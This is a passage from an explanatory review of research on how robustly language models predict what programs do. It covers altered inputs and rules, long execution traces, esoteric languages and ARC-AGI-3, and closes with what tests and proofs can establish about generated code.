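That result is out of date. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports scores of about 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Spiess and colleagues then tested whether the models could do as well on variations of the same tasks. For 684 of the functions, they generated ten altered inputs each. In a separate test, they renamed the variables, which changes how the program looks but not what it does.

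| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Functions with every input right | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro's results are good evidence that a large model can follow short programs reliably, including on inputs that are not in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had the same score on the original benchmark but did much worse on both variations. Its errors were concentrated in certain functions. It got all ten inputs right for 56% of functions, but would have done so for only about 10% if it had failed independently on about 20% of inputs.

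GPT-5.2's score on the original functions and inputs also fell, to 76.2%, when Spiess and colleagues changed the instructions to tell it to track types and consider errors. The high score seems to be the exception, since the model scored between 75% and 80% in all the other conditions. Memorized benchmark answers could produce this pattern. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, may have done better because it was less overfitted. They used each model's default settings, so differences in how much the models reasoned before answering may also have contributed.

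The wording mattered even more for inputs that make a function crash. With the original instructions, which called for an output value and did not mention errors, GPT-5.2 predicted the correct error only 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. When the instructions mentioned errors, the scores rose to 81% and 98%. The lower scores mostly measured how literally the models followed the instructions, not whether they could predict the crash.

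Models were generally less accurate on longer execution paths. Average accuracy across the study's 14 models, most of them small, was 59% when a run involved at most one loop or branch decision and 34% when it involved more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro did not show this decline. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) also found that predictions of loops and branches became substantially worse on more complex programs, particularly those with conditions nested inside loops or other conditions.

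### Longer runs and values in the middle

CRUXEval's functions are too short to show how models handle long runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test built from 371 Python and C++ programs, including contest solutions and textbook algorithms. Each of its 400 cases has one input that gives a short run and another that gives a longer one. Models answered four questions per case, predicting the final output for each input and, in the longer run, the values of selected variables partway through a loop and just after it. They could not execute code or use other tools.

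| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The effect of reasoning fits the theory of shortcuts, since written steps let a model apply the execution rules many more times than it has layers. But providers define their reasoning settings differently, so the gap does not isolate the effect of writing out states.

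A model could give the correct answer on a long run without executing every step. One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. For the long run, Chen and colleagues used the pair 01 repeated 501 times. The total is 2, 6 and 12 after one, two and three pairs, and n(n + 1) after n pairs. A model could use this formula to calculate the correct output, 501 × 502 = 251,502, without running the loop 1,002 times. The formula works only for a repeating input, though, whereas executing the loop works for any string.

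Variable values after the loop were harder to predict than the final output of the same run, perhaps partly because the output often depends on only some of the variables. However, the two kinds of question also differ in format, and the variable questions use a modified program that stops early. Long runs may also involve larger values and different branches than short ones. Chen and colleagues therefore caution that their results do not isolate the effect of length or show how the models track state.

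Still, longer runs were harder overall. In 2,397 comparisons between a shorter and a longer run of the same Python program, each using the same model for both, the model was right only on the shorter run in 528 cases and only on the longer run in 147. The hardest program was a library routine for finding the minimum-cost flow through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, none of them about intermediate values, and the other models answered none correctly. Results from one routine do not show how models do on library code in general.

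### Training on the states themselves

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) adds the missing states to the training data of Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The team collected over 120 million Python functions, ran them on generated inputs and recorded the local variables after each line. In the training text, the resulting variables follow each executed line, with a short mark for values that have not changed. For the program at the start of this section, the record would give `a = 4` and the value 4, then `b = a + 3` and the value 7. The model learns to predict the next line and the next state.

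To isolate the effect of these records, the Meta team trained smaller versions with 8 billion parameters. Adding the records raised the score on CRUXEval's output task from 44.6% to 73.9%, but did not help with repairing real software. The share of problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding records of an agent editing and testing code raised that share to 22.1%. At least at this size, a large improvement in predicting what programs do was not enough to improve a model's ability to repair them.

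The full-size model predicted 66.6% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it answered directly and 87.7% when it first wrote out every state. It reached 94.3% when it reasoned freely in ordinary language, although this took more than twice as many tokens. When reasoning freely, the model can summarize repeated steps or look for a pattern, so simulating every step may not be the best way to predict an output.

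Simulation alone cannot show that a program never stops, because that requires an argument covering all future steps. On a set of 230 programs, half of which never stop, the Code World Model with reasoning and Qwen3-32B, a general model from Alibaba, both scored about 94%. Qwen3-32B's score suggests that training on execution records is not necessary for this skill. The Meta team warns that the programs were small and unlike real software, in which endless loops are rare.

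### Where written-out traces go wrong

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines how the Code World Model fails. The simplest problem is that the model can reach its token limit before it finishes writing a trace. By the Meta team's figures, each step, meaning a line and its resulting state, takes about 23 tokens on average. Rahmani's limit of 8,000 tokens therefore allows about 350 steps, and a two-line loop would exhaust it after about 175 passes. This problem caused 4.1 percentage points of the failures on HumanEval, another set of short programs, but only 0.8 on CRUXEval.

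Strings (text values) made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. Rahmani then tested programs that apply several string functions in a row, such as reversing a string and then adding a prefix. When the chosen functions were tested individually, the model was right 95.3% of the time on average. If errors were independent, it would be right about 79% of the time on five functions in a row, but it was right only 25% of the time.

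Rahmani attributes this to how language models divide text into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token by themselves, but that token does not appear when the same characters occur inside "a-.-.b", so the model fails to find the separator when splitting the string. This explanation fits the examples, but Rahmani did not test it by training a model that reads single characters.

There were no errors on similar programs for seven other kinds of data, including numbers, lists and true-or-false values. Large numbers could still be a weak point, since language models have made carrying errors in arithmetic and there were only ten programs of each kind. A model with a true success rate of 74% would get all ten right about 5% of the time.

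The most informative test used programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of a few variables, with lines such as `a, b, c = b, c, a`. With five variables, a network with a fixed number of layers probably has no shortcut for computing the final values. The Code World Model avoids that limit by writing out the state after each step, but its accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 steps. It usually failed because it wrote down the wrong next line of the program, which made all later values wrong.

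When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps, or about one error per 1,200 steps. The model had therefore learned how each line changes the variables, but it often got the next line wrong. The next line to run is part of a program's state, so the model failed to track the state even though it updated the variables almost perfectly. The taxi network with an accurate street map failed in a similar way.

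### Networks that replace a single program

Neural surrogates are networks trained to imitate a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, without seeing its source code. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (2021) distinguishes three uses. A surrogate can run in place of the program, often faster. It can be trained further, for example to make a simulation match real experiments. It can also help find good inputs for the original program, because the standard methods for adjusting a network's parameters can also adjust its inputs.

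A language model that reads a program's source can work out what a branch does even if nobody has ever run that branch. A surrogate doesn't see the source, so its accuracy depends on which execution paths, or sequences of instructions, its training examples caused the program to run. *Turaco* (Renda, Ding and Carbin, 2023) illustrates the problem with a short graphics program that computes the brightness of a point from the height of the sun, s, and a property of the material, e, both of which range from −1 to 1.

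| Path | Condition | Brightness | Share of inputs | Examples needed, relative to night | Recommended share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | s below 0 | 0.1e | 50% | 1 | 36.9% |
| Twilight | s from 0 to 0.1 | s + 0.1e | 10% | 1.4 | 14.0% |
| Day | s above 0.1 | s + se | 40% | 3.7 | 49.1% |

A surrogate trained only on night-time examples could learn 0.1e perfectly, but if it applied the same formula at s = 1 and e = 1, it would output 0.1 instead of 2. More night-time examples would not correct this, just as more recordings from one basin of attraction did not help networks learn the other. In an earlier project, Renda and other researchers trained a surrogate for a processor simulator on data that rarely reached some of the simulator's paths, and the surrogate's predictions for those paths were highly inaccurate.

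Sampling in proportion to how often each path occurs is better but not ideal, because some paths are harder to learn. The day path multiplies two inputs, so it needs more examples to reach the same accuracy. Renda and colleagues analyze the source code to estimate an upper limit on how many examples each path needs, then divide the training data to minimize an upper limit on the average error. The recommended shares in the table are proportional to the cube root of p²c, where p is a path's share of inputs and c is the number of examples it needs relative to the night path. This division is best if the error on each path is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples.

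In this example, the method reduced error by 15% on average across different amounts of data, compared with sampling by frequency alone. It reduced error by about 5% across a range of real programs and by 17% to 44% for part of a video game's graphics engine. In some cases chosen to expose its weaknesses, the method increased error by up to 500%, so an estimate based on the source code can also mislead.

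Renda and colleagues train a separate network for each path through a program and use the program's own conditions to choose between them, so the networks don't have to learn which inputs follow which path. This avoids a difficult part of imitating a program, but it requires access to the source code, and a path with no training examples still has no reliable surrogate.

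## What happens when the language or its rules are unfamiliar

A model that predicts what Python programs do may have learned Python's execution rules, or only how common Python code tends to behave. Either would lead to the same answers on ordinary programs. Researchers can test which one the model learned by changing the rules while keeping the task the same. A model that follows the rules should adjust its answers, while one that relies on how common code behaves should keep giving the answers that were right under the old rules.

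### Two swapped functions

In Python, `len` returns the length of a list or text, and `print` displays a value. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, swapped the two names by putting a line such as `len, print = print, len` at the top of a program. The program then begins a function that should display the length of x. The usual way to finish it is `print(len(x))`, but after the swap the correct code is `len(print(x))`, because `print` now returns the length and `len` displays it. If x is the list [5, 8, 9], the correct code displays 3, while the usual code displays the whole list and then crashes because it tries to measure the empty value that the display function returns.

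Python allows such reassignments, so anyone who knows its rules can work out the answer. The swap only makes a very common pattern wrong.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 items like this from functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities that models gave to the two versions. Every model gave the habitual version a higher probability. This tendency was stronger in larger models within two families of text models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT. Models trained mainly on code showed no clear trend with size.

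This test has two weaknesses. The models may have seen the habitual version in training, since it was the function's original text, while the correct version probably didn't exist anywhere. Probability also measures what people are likely to write, which is not quite the same as what a model can work out. To avoid the second problem, the researchers showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose the correct version 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose it less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were consistently applying the usual meanings.

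*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on altered versions of many familiar tasks, including Python with list positions that start from 1. For the list above, `x[1]` is 8 in ordinary Python, where positions start from 0, but 5 under the altered rule. The models did substantially worse on the altered tasks, whether or not they reasoned step by step, but mostly better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that it had understood the altered rule, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain its drop. The models had some general ability at these tasks, but part of their performance depended on familiar conditions.

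All the models in both studies are now several generations old.

### Formal rules, standard and altered

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete rules of a language. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language. Each prompt contains a program, one solved example and a formal list of execution rules, such as the rule that `+` between two values gives their sum. The model must predict the final value of every variable, and an answer counts as correct only if every value is right.

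The researchers altered the rules in two ways. In the first, familiar operators swap meanings, so `7 + 2` is 5 and `6 * 2` is 3. In the second, symbols from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, but the symbol that replaces `+` still adds. The table shows the share of 162 short, human-written programs that each of six of the model configurations got right.

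| Model | No rules supplied | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | 31% | 26% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with written reasoning | 68% | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The last four models reason before they answer. For nearly all of the 11 models in the study, swapped meanings hurt performance more than new symbols did. This is good evidence that the models rely on familiar meanings out of habit. If they merely had trouble looking up rules, new symbols should be at least as hard, because a model has to look up every one. But new symbols have no familiar meaning to interfere.

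The weaker models kept applying the standard rules even when they reasoned in writing. Written reasoning tripled GPT-4o-mini's accuracy under the standard rules but left its accuracy at 2% under the swapped ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 3 points from the swap, so not all language models fail this way. It did worse on longer programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used randomly generated programs and programs that a language model had translated from C++.

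| Programs | Median length | Model | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Translated | 106 lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 96% | 76% | 86% |
| Randomly generated | 794 lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 26% | 49% |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 51% | 14% | 23% |

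### Slips, rule sheets and odd symbols

A person executing an 800-line program by hand, with `+` meaning subtraction, would make mistakes even after learning the rule. Some of Gemini's drop on the generated programs may likewise come from rare slips that add up over a long run.

A rough calculation suggests that the length of the generated programs explains only part of the drop in Gemini's accuracy under the swapped rules. A typical human-written program runs for 20 steps and a generated one for 190. On the human-written programs, the swap lowered accuracy from 100% to 97%. If the swap adds the same small risk of error at every step, and swapped runs are about as long as standard ones, accuracy on the generated programs should fall from 69% to about 52%, but it fell to 26%. Some of the remaining drop may occur because each step of a generated program involves more operators. All-or-nothing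 scoring doesn't fully explain the drop either, since the average share of variables Gemini got right in a generated program also fell, from 94% under the standard rules to 53% under the swapped ones.

The strictest test asked for every rule and every intermediate state in order. Gemini produced 25% of the records perfectly under each of the three versions of the rules in the table above, and most other models produced none. Since altering the rules did not change Gemini's score, the obstacle here seems to be the length and exactness of the record.

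Including rules in the prompt can also lower accuracy, even when they are the standard ones. Qwen2.5 32B, answering directly, got 50% of the human-written programs right with no rules and only 29% with the standard rules. To measure the effect of altering the rules fairly, the figures above compare altered rules with standard rules that are also in the prompt. Accuracy also depends on the form of the rules. The tables use 36 fairly coarse rules. With 78 finer rules, QwQ 32B's accuracy under swapped meanings fell from 71% to 7%, although it scored 98% on the standard language with either set. The finer rules raised o3-mini's accuracy under the swap from 41% to 63%.

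Thimmaiah and colleagues checked that the models could read the notation. Most models matched rules to plain descriptions correctly nearly every time. The check covered one rule at a time, so the models may still have trouble finding the right rule among dozens.

A language model may split a rare symbol into several tokens, which could also explain its errors. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that are each a single token, and its accuracy fell from 8.2% to 6.2%. Tokenization therefore does not explain this model's failure, but GPT-4o-mini is small, and the researchers did not repeat the check on the stronger models.

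*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) removes two of these difficulties. Its new symbols are all single tokens, and the answers are short because the model only has to say whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error, and name the rule behind any error. For example, if a program sets `n` to 0 and then computes `i / n`, the standard rules make this a division by zero. When `*` and `/` swap meanings, the same line is a valid multiplication, and `i * n` causes the error instead.

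The models still did especially poorly under altered rules, with or without written reasoning, and accuracy also fell on longer programs. Long answers and split symbols therefore can't be the only causes. But Marinov and colleagues tested only open-source models, while the best results in the earlier study came from a closed one. Neither group tested a closed model newer than 2025, so it is still unknown whether the strongest models of late 2026 fail on long programs with swapped operators.

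### Rare languages, with and without tools

Esoteric languages provide a more natural test than altered rules. Programmers invent these languages as jokes or puzzles, and they rarely appear in training data. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted about 685,000 GitHub projects tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare.

Brainfuck has eight commands and a row of memory cells. The code `[->+<]` adds one cell to the next, and means "until this cell is zero, take 1 from it, move right, add 1, and move back". Befunge-98 programs are grids of instructions that can run in any direction. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. Unlambda builds everything by combining functions. All five languages can express any program that Python can.

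Sharma and Chopra gave five models the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and esoteric languages such as Befunge-98. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 5 of the 80 in any one language, even with the documentation in the prompt. Adding three solved examples raised the average by less than a percentage point. GPT-5.4 got the best result, solving 9 problems in Befunge-98 when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the output of the interpreter (the software that runs the program). No model solved any problem in the esoteric languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

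In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid code, but many of its programs did the wrong thing when run, for instance because they operated on the wrong cell. In the three rarer languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts were not valid programs.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to unfamiliarity, but these languages are also hard by design. A Python programmer can write `a + b` without deciding where in memory to keep the two numbers, while a Brainfuck programmer has to manage every memory cell, and the programs get long. A fairer test would use a language as convenient as Python and as rare as Brainfuck.

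The same group later let models work on the problems as agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). Each agent could edit files and run programs without limit, but had only three attempts per problem at a hidden test. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The table compares the two models that appear in both studies.

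| Model and setting | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, documentation only | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, up to five rounds of feedback | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, agent with tools | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5, documentation only | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, up to five rounds of feedback | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
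| Kimi K2.5, agent with tools | 5.0% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 2.5% |

With tools, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting closed what had looked like an almost total performance gap. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87% over the four languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66%, GPT-5.4 mini 33% and Claude Haiku 4.5 25%. All six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real Python projects, so success with familiar software is a poor predictor of how well an agent will cope with an unfamiliar language.

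### How the agents did it

The strongest agents often used metaprogramming, writing Python programs that generated Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code rather than writing that code directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. In the generator, Opus could name memory cells and reuse code.

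When Sharma and colleagues forbade agents from using Python to generate their Brainfuck code, Opus went from solving 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The drop fits better with agents that had learned the rules but lost track of the state in programs thousands of symbols long than with agents that had never learned Brainfuck. An agent can write a working generator only if it has learned what each Brainfuck command does or finds out by testing. The Code World Model similarly updated variables almost perfectly but lost track of its place in the program.

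Even without generators, the two agents solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems, while GPT-5.4 solved 5 with five rounds of feedback. Much of that difference is probably because the agents could run and correct their code as many times as they wanted.

Feedback and advice were not enough for the weaker agents. Haiku stayed near the bottom on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 however many times it could run its programs. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a description of the generator method, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description. When given a small library of working generator code, which contained no solutions to the problems, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Evidently these two models could use the method but could not build the difficult parts of it themselves.

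The experiment by Sharma and colleagues is better evidence about working in rare languages than about learning new ones from nothing. They do not claim that the languages were new to the models. The developers of the best models don't publish their training data, and a model could learn Brainfuck's eight commands from 2,028 projects.

### Changing the appearance and keeping the behavior

Researchers can also keep the rules the same and change only how a program looks, for instance by renaming `total` to `q7` throughout. A model that follows the execution rules should give the same answer as before.

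*When Names Disappear* (2025) distinguishes what a program does from what its author intended, which names often reveal. If a model summarizes a function less well once its names are removed, the model may have lost information that the rest of the code doesn't contain. The code without those names still determines the function's output, so missing information can't explain why a model predicts that output less accurately.

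*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) asked models to work out what kinds of values a function accepts and returns, which can be determined from the code alone. When names in the code were consistently replaced, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 kept 64% of its original accuracy and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 62%, making them the most robust of the leading models.

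The gap was much smaller for one newer model on a different task. Spiess and colleagues, who found that renaming variables barely affected Gemini 3 Pro, also changed the structure of short Python functions. They turned one kind of loop into another, swapped the branches of conditions and inserted code that never runs. Gemini's accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 99.2% to 95.8%. GPT-5.2's fell to about 76%, but it scored about the same on their other variations, so this drop is weak evidence that the model depended on how the code looked.

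Average accuracy can also hide how often answers change. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small open models on writing checks for hardware designs. Renaming lowered the first model's accuracy by 1 point and raised the second's by almost 10. But it also made 10.2% of the first model's right answers and 19.5% of the second's wrong, while an even larger number of the second model's wrong answers became right. Adding redundant parentheses, such as `(a + b)` for `a + b`, made 21.8% and 27.0% of their right answers wrong, respectively. The experiment couldn't show whether the cause was tokenization, coding-style habits or something else.

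Misleading names are worse than meaningless ones, for people as well as for models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and models on deliberately obscured code and found that reasoning models tended to have trouble with the same tasks as people. Misleading names made the models' confidence less reliable. In the worst-affected group of programs, the models were right only 21% of the time, and 10% of their answers were confident errors. Experienced programmers also misread a function called `sort` that does not sort, so such errors don't show that a model lacks the execution rules. It may have learned the rules but not apply them when a name suggests an answer. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that renaming can change what a model concludes about otherwise unchanged code. It similarly does not infer a flaw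 in the architecture, and treats names as useful evidence that is sometimes false.

### Rules that have to be discovered

In all these tests, the rules were either in the prompt or could be learned from the training data. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, supplies no rules. It consists of small interactive environments, similar to video games, in which the player has to act to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. The plan for the benchmark in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities it should test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calls the central skill "world model induction", or building an internal picture of an environment by exploring it and then correcting that picture.

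*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level a player completes by how few actions the player needed compared with people, including actions spent exploring. A system that tried actions at random until something worked would score close to zero even if it eventually finished. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the system solved 60% of the environments.

People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. The same model did well in Brainfuck, where it could read about the commands and the task was clear. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the environments), according to the foundation's *OpenAI's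 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

This rise is strong evidence that such systems do not always fail when the rules are new. The scoring makes it hard to succeed by luck, so Astra must have inferred a good deal about each environment from few observations. A player can also run experiments by acting, and these can answer questions that the causal hierarchy theorem shows observation alone leaves open.

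The scores are much weaker evidence of what the network had learned beforehand. Astra may have learned general methods for exploring and testing guesses, which would let it discover a rule that its training never contained. That is different from learning a system's dynamics from recordings, as a weather model has to do. It is also unknown how closely the environments resemble games in Astra's training data. A player can finish a level knowing only the rules that matter there, so a high score doesn't show that it could predict the effect of every action in every state.

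The software around the model also made a large difference. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the record of the session that the model can consult. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. The gap suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already seen.

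Low scores on altered rules and high scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore compatible. In the tests with formal rules, a model that reads `+` as addition out of habit gets no sign that it is wrong, whereas an agent that can run its code often does. If the agent wrote `print(len(x))` after the swap, the code would crash, and it could try the other order. But some mistakes don't cause an error. Suppose a program swaps `min` and `max`, which normally return the smallest and largest values in a list, and the agent uses them in the usual way. The code still runs, and a test on the list [4, 4] gives the expected answer of 4, so the agent would find the mistake only by testing a list with different values.

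## What this implies for trusting generated code

People who run generated code usually cannot find out whether the model followed the language's execution rules or relied on patterns in its training data. They can, however, test the program, read it, or prove that it meets a specification. How far to trust the program then depends on what those checks can establish about untried inputs.

### New combinations of familiar parts

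A weather model always forecasts the same atmosphere, but a code model has to produce a new system for almost every request. A language with 1,000 commonly used functions would allow 10¹⁵ sequences of five calls. A trillion lines of code would contain at most 0.1% of these sequences, even if a different one started at every line. Most of the sequences would be useless, but each project also adds its own functions, data and requirements.

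A model that has learned what each function does can work out what five of them do in a row, even if the combination is new to it, provided it keeps track of the state. But functions that work on their own can still fail when combined. If one function returns a waiting time in seconds and another reads it as milliseconds, both can pass their own tests, and the program that joins them will wait a thousandth as long as it should.

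A program's text is a poor guide to its behavior. A small edit can greatly change a program's results, and programs that look very different can give the same results. For example, a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n gives the same result as the formula n(n + 1)/2.

### One missing character

Suppose a shop accepts a gift card if the price is at most the card's balance. The program should test `price <= balance`, but the model writes `price < balance`. The two versions give different results only when the price equals the balance.

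A tester who fixes the balance and draws prices at random from all 32-bit integers has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of exposing the error with each test. A million tests would have about a 0.02% chance of finding it. The tester would need about 3 billion tests for an even chance.

A single test with the price equal to the balance always finds the error, so a tester who knows where a program's behavior changes needs very few tests. Random inputs do not provide that knowledge, and tests at other prices give no hint of a problem because the program handles all of those prices correctly.

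The error may also be much more common in use than in testing. If 1% of customers spend exactly the balance on their card, the program fails 43 million times as often in use as in the random tests, an increase that the density-ratio bound allows.

### What 300 passed tests show

Random tests can still put a statistical limit on how often a program fails. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n tests, the limit at this confidence is about 3/n, so showing that a program fails less than once in a million inputs takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

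Passing random tests is evidence of a low failure rate only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If the gift-card program passed on a million random prices, a tester could correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than about 3 random prices in a million, even though it fails for 1 customer in 100. The tester also needs some way to recognize a wrong output.

The calculation also assumes that nobody used the tests to choose or correct the program. Coding agents often violate this assumption because they revise their code until it passes. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs, each of which fails on a different 1% of inputs. The chance that at least one of them passes all 300 tests is about 63%, and the agent will submit that one. To restore the 1% limit, the tester needs 300 inputs that the agent has not seen.

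### What a proof can and cannot settle

A proof can cover every input at once, but no method can settle every question about every program. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to properties of what programs compute, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program returns the square of its input n. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then returns `n*n`. The new program returns the square if P eventually stops, and returns nothing if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops, but Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program.

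The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. It also allows a checker that sometimes gives no answer, as long as the answers it does give are right. Take a loop that sets `total` to 0 and `i` to 1, then, while `i <= n`, adds `i` to `total` and 1 to `i`. Before every pass,

total = i(i − 1)/2.

The equation total = i(i − 1)/2 holds at the start, when both sides are 0. If it holds before a pass, the new total is i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2, which is the correct value for the next i. The loop stops at i = n + 1, so the final total is n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n from 0 upwards.

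A statement like this one, which stays true through every pass of the loop, is called a loop invariant. If the model had written `i < n`, the loop would have stopped at i = n with a total of n(n − 1)/2, and the last step of the proof would have failed. The proof also assumes that numbers can grow without limit. For n = 100,000 the total is 5,000,050,000, which does not fit in 32 bits, so a proof about real software has to use its programming language's arithmetic rules.

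### The case for trusting the checker

If a reliable checker can confirm that a program is correct, it may not matter whether the model that wrote it has learned how programs behave. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how somebody found the two factors. A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates its specification, so a model that relies on heuristics may need many attempts, but none of its incorrect programs will be accepted. On this view, failures such as the drops under altered rules increase the number of attempts needed without making the accepted code more dangerous to use.

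*VERINA* (2025) similarly argues that models could make software more reliable by producing code, specifications and proofs together. Researchers mostly test this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for Rust; and Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. A specification usually consists of a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs.

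Models can often write code to a formal specification and prove it correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested them on this task, and they succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of verification in Dafny, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Adding a plain-language description of the problem made no significant difference.

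### Faults in the specification

Most people who ask a model for code describe what they want in ordinary language, so somebody still has to write the formal specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) illustrates how writing one can go wrong, using a program that searches a sorted list. The program should return the first position of a number, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

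| Fault in the specification | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| It allows only lists without repeated numbers | It excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program that fails on repeated numbers can pass verification |
| It allows unsorted lists | It includes 3, 2, 3 | A correct program for sorted lists can fail verification |
| It does not allow the answer −1 | It rejects −1 when 24 is absent | A correct program fails verification |
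| It allows any position of the number | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program can pass verification |

The second and third faults waste effort, but somebody will probably notice them because they make a correct program fail. The first and last are more dangerous because they let a faulty program pass.

Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They converted each specification into a program that accepts or rejects examples, then ran it on the contest's tests and on inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51% to 58%, and they often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

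The true rates are probably lower, because the measured success rate kept falling as the researchers added more varied tests. Another language model, asked to judge the specifications, missed 26% of the faults that the tests found, so its judgment was not a good substitute for running the specifications.

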